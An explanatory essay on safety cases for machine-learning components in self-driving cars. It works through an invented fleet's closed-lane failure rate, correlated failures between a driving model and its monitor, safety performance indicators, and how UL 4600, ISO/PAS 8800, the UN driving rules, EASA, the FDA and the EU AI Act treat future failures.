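The invented fleet from earlier drives 2 million miles a week, meets 40 closed lanes in that time, and would enter one in 200 of them. Suppose its operator adds a monitor and routes the cars around scheduled roadworks. A short safety case for this one failure mode might look like this:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The fleet enters a closed lane at most once in 250 million miles. An entry means that the whole car passes the first cone or barrier. | The rows below |
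| Operating domain | Cars avoid scheduled closures, so they meet eight closed lanes a week instead of 40. | Road authorities' schedules and fleet records |
| Estimated rate | With its monitor switched on, the car enters at most one closed lane in 1,000. | 3,000 staged closures without an entry |
| Monitor | A second network looks for closures and makes the car brake. | The same 3,000 closures |
| Verified fallback | The car stops within 100 metres from 65 miles per hour on a dry road, or from 57 on a wet one. | A mathematical proof and brake tests |
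| Refutation | One entry in the first six weeks, or two in the first 44 | Incident records |

Eight closed lanes in 2 million miles is one every 250,000 miles. If the car enters at most one in 1,000 of them, the fleet enters at most one every 250 million miles, or one every 125 weeks. The figure of 3,000 closures comes from the rule of three, so this part of the argument holds with 95% confidence.

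Restricting where the cars drive can undermine the test. Once the cars avoid scheduled roadworks, most of the lane closures they still encounter are unscheduled, such as those at a crash scene with flares and a police car. If the team staged neat rows of cones, it mainly tested closures that the cars now avoid.

The safety case also needs a separate argument for the fallback. Koopman and Widen (2024) cite reports that robotaxis in San Francisco interfered with emergency responders, in some cases by stopping to avoid the risk of a crash. Suppose the invented monitor stops a car needlessly once every 100,000 miles. The fleet would then make 500 needless stops in the 25 weeks it takes the monitor to prevent one entry. If all of them happened on busy freeways and one in 50 led to a crash, the monitor would cause ten crashes for each entry it prevented. The operator would need far fewer false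 alarms, or a gentler fallback such as slowing down, before this safety case could justify deployment.

The last row lists the results that would prove the claim wrong. If the fleet's true rate were exactly at the claimed limit, the chance of an entry in the first six weeks would be just under 5%, and so would the chance of two or more in 44 weeks. Eleven entries in 40 days, as Waymo had in the autumn, would refute such a claim. Six weeks without an entry would not confirm it, because even a fleet whose true rate was ten times the limit would have a 62% chance of that result.

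### When the monitor misses the same closures

The operator could have calculated the rate instead of testing the whole car. If the driving model enters one closed lane in 200 and the monitor overlooks one in ten, multiplying the two gives one entry in 2,000. But the correct formula is

P(entry) = P(driving model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the driving model fails)

The second factor equals the monitor's ordinary miss rate only if the two fail independently.

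Suppose the car sees one closed lane in ten against a low sun. The table compares two monitors, one that uses the same camera as the driving model and one that uses a laser scanner. Each monitor misses 1,000 of 10,000 closed lanes. Within each column, the driving model and the monitor fail independently.

| | 9,000 closures in good light | 1,000 closures in low sun | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
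| Driving model fails | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Camera monitor misses | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Entries with camera monitor | 0.2 | 27 | 27 |
| Laser monitor misses | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Entries with laser monitor | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

With the camera monitor, the car enters one closed lane in 367, more than five times as many as the multiplication predicts. With the laser monitor, it enters one in 10,000, a fifth as many as predicted. The monitors have the same overall miss rate, but only the laser monitor works well where the driving model is weak.

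In general, if f and m are the failure probabilities of the driving model and the monitor in each kind of situation,

P(entry) = average of f × average of m + covariance of f and m

The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both, and negative when one tends to do well where the other does badly.

Training on similar data makes a positive covariance likely. According to the National Academies, machine learning tends to make more mistakes on uncommon cases than on common ones. If both networks learned from photographs with few closures in low sun, both will probably make more mistakes on those closures. Labelling errors can have the same effect. If the labellers overlooked cones in the glare, both networks learned from the same wrong labels.

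A related problem is that a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs can miss some of them. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the aspects of an image that its training requires. If every cone in the training data was orange, the network may have no internal number that distinguishes an orange cone from a green one. The monitor would then not flag a green cone as unusual, even though the driving model has never learned what a green cone means.

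To measure how far the monitor's failures depend on the driving model's, engineers have to test the monitor on closures where the driving model fails, and they may have few of those. Staging 2,000 closures produces about ten such failures. If the monitor catches all ten, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 failures, or about 5,800 staged closures. Testing the whole car takes only 3,000 closures to show that it enters at most one closed lane in 1,000, and it requires no assumption about independence. For a claim of one in a million, however, the whole-car test would take 3 million closures, so a developer is more likely to multiply the two failure rates when nobody can check the result by testing.

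### The National Academies' findings

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2025 National Academies report, concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot by themselves achieve the low error rates safety engineers expect. The best vision program it cites misclassified 3% of images in a standard benchmark, whereas safety engineers commonly expect an error rate of one in a billion.

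The two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million, but they can't be compared directly, because the first counts misclassified images and the report gives no unit for the second. A car takes many images of the same cone, and misreading one rarely causes a crash. The report also describes the field as of the end of 2024. Its argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, because even a much better classifier would fall far short of one error in a billion.

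The National Academies therefore want engineers to design systems that stay safe when a learned component is wrong. They suggest adding radar or laser sensors, which may work when a camera fails, and having each component report how uncertain it is so that the system can respond. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead could slow down and try again. These measures help only to the extent that the extra sensors fail in different situations from the camera and the component reports high uncertainty when it is wrong.

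Engineers can estimate how often a detector will overlook unfamiliar objects by testing it on held-out examples. But that estimate assumes that future surprises will resemble those examples, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment. The same problem affects a detector that monitors whether a car is still within its operating domain. If a learned fog detector misses fog, the car may keep driving in conditions that its safety case excludes.

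The report recommends dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. A high average accuracy would then not be enough to pass a network that does badly in rare situations. The report also recommends that a separate team collect the test data, so that the tests are less likely to have the same gaps as the training data. Independent teams can still overlook the same things, as earlier experiments with separately written programs showed.

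In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes two members of the committee on why machine learning researchers and safety engineers find it hard to work together. Thomas Dietterich says the researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers restrict the domain to make a system safe, while machine learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

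### Safety performance indicators

Engineers can take measurements after release to check assumptions that they could not check before. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) includes both lagging measures, such as the number of collisions, and leading ones, such as how often a single sensor fails to detect a pedestrian. A leading indicator can reveal a problem while the other sensors are still preventing harm. Slides by Edge Case Research (2020), a safety company, list questions that engineers should use indicators to answer, including whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected.

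The closed-lane case, with the laser monitor, might have these four indicators:

| Assumption | Measurement | Expected | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet meets eight closed lanes a week | Closed lanes on the cars' routes | 80 in ten weeks | 110 |
| The driving model fails at one in 200 | Times the monitor stops a car from entering | 1 in 25 weeks | 4 |
| The monitor misses one in ten | Closed lanes it does not report | 8 in ten weeks | 16 |
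| The car can see the first cone from 100 metres | Distance at first detection | At least 100 metres | Any shorter distance at 65 miles per hour |

If the assumptions hold, each of the three counts has less than a 2% chance of reaching its warning level in one such period.

Suppose an update makes the driving model five times worse. With the laser monitor, a car would enter a closed lane once every 250 weeks on average instead of every 1,250, and the operator might not see this happen for years. But the monitor would stop a car about every five weeks instead of every 25, so the fourth intervention would come after about 20 weeks on average. The operator would then learn that an assumption had failed, probably before any car had entered a closed lane.

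Some of these measurements need a source outside the car. If the driving model and the monitor both overlook a closure, the car's records will not contain it. The operator could compare the cars' routes with the road authority's records of where crews worked, but those records may leave out a lane that the police closed for half an hour, which is the kind of closure the cars still meet.

An indicator also needs a response that the operator has chosen in advance, such as taking the cars off freeways after the fourth intervention. Otherwise the operator can explain away each warning as it comes.

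### What rules ask about future failures

UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address but defines no pass/fail criteria, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, so it does not set how safe a vehicle has to be. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes it as a standard for the quality of the safety argument, not a test. The closed-lane case could satisfy such a standard with a limit of either one entry in 250 million miles or one in 25 million.

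ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the older road-vehicle standards to AI components. It calls for a safety lifecycle, an assurance argument and measures during operation, but leaves developers to set the acceptable failure rate.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after release, and install data recorders. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, found no quantitative performance requirements in it and called the safety case its "center of gravity".

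The forum adopted two texts, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The first has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. A country that cannot adopt it must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Canada has signalled it will adopt at least part of it, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but Sidley expects that the United States almost certainly will not. The second text falls under a different treaty. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave that treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

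The UN reporting rules could still miss warnings that would help predict failures. According to Consumer Reports (2026), the draft requires manufacturers to notify authorities quickly of critical events, report other significant events soon afterwards, and send periodic reports on broader trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, says the thresholds for individual reports include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. If a car enters a closed lane but causes no injury or damage, the incident would meet neither threshold and might appear only in a periodic report.

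In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers of aircraft systems to document how they collected data and trained a model, and to check during operation that inputs stay within the model's domain. Aviation's existing numerical targets still apply to the aircraft as a whole. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications based on this work.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices seek authorisation for future updates by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria. For example, a plan for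 a tumour detector might require each retrained version to miss no more than 5% of tumours in a fixed test set. The plan addresses the problem of updates invalidating old evidence, but only for changes the manufacturer foresaw.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's life and to report serious incidents. The Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own legislation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

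| | Failure rate | Monitoring in use | Incident reports to authorities | Required process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Developer chooses | Safety performance indicators | No | Safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer chooses | Measures during operation | No | Safety lifecycle and assurance argument |
| UN driving rules | None set | Performance in service | Yes | Audited safety management and safety case |
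| EASA's concept paper | Existing aviation targets | Whether inputs stay in the domain | Under existing aviation rules | Documented data and training |
| FDA change plans | Manufacturer proposes criteria | Depends on the plan | Under separate device rules | Authorised plan for updates |
| EU AI Act | None set | Performance throughout the system's life | Yes, for serious incidents | Risk and quality management |

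None of the six requires a developer to predict when the next failure will happen. Only aviation starts from a numerical failure rate that a regulator set, and that number predates machine learning.

### Should regulators set a number?

Consumer advocates and carmakers both complain that the UN standard of a "competent and careful human driver" provides no way to measure compliance. Consumer Reports calls the comparison insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and NHTSA can check. It also wants companies to report the miles their systems drive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective because manufacturers certify their own cars.

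Supporters of numerical targets want a claim that evidence can contradict. Outsiders can check an operator's promise of at most one entry in 250 million miles by counting the entries and the miles. An operator that promises only that its cars pose no unreasonable risk can argue after every entry that the risk was still reasonable. Koopman objects to the phrase "no unreasonable risk" because he thinks it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled. He compares this to calling food "non-toxic" when people want to know whether it is edible.

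Critics reply that a precise number can be worse than no number if the evidence cannot support it. Since testing cannot confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a developer that must meet that target may be tempted to multiply the failure rates of several safeguards without evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation takes a position between the two sides. It says that nobody can currently quantify the human-driver standard and that writing it into law too early could create confusion. It prefers measurable criteria for individual scenarios. It also objects to the draft's absolute rule that automated driving must not cause collisions, because sensors can be blocked and braking takes distance. Carmakers have an interest in avoiding strict limits, but their point about scenarios is consistent with the National Academies' recommendation.

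Much of the disagreement depends on how low the failure rate has to be. Developers can use a test track to check a limit of one entry in 1,000 closed lanes, and a regulator could reasonably demand that evidence. For a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the regulator would learn more from asking which assumptions the claim rests on and how the developer will notice if any of them are wrong. A car can also meet the limits for every listed scenario and still fail in a situation that nobody listed.

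Developers who set their own numerical targets may choose ones that are easy to meet. Consumer Reports therefore wants someone independent to assess safety cases, since otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its product is safe enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation answers that outside reviewers use subjective judgement too and may lack the expertise to assess automated driving in complex situations. But in the closed-lane case, even a reviewer who didn't understand the neural network could ask how many of the 3,000 staged closures looked like a crash scene.
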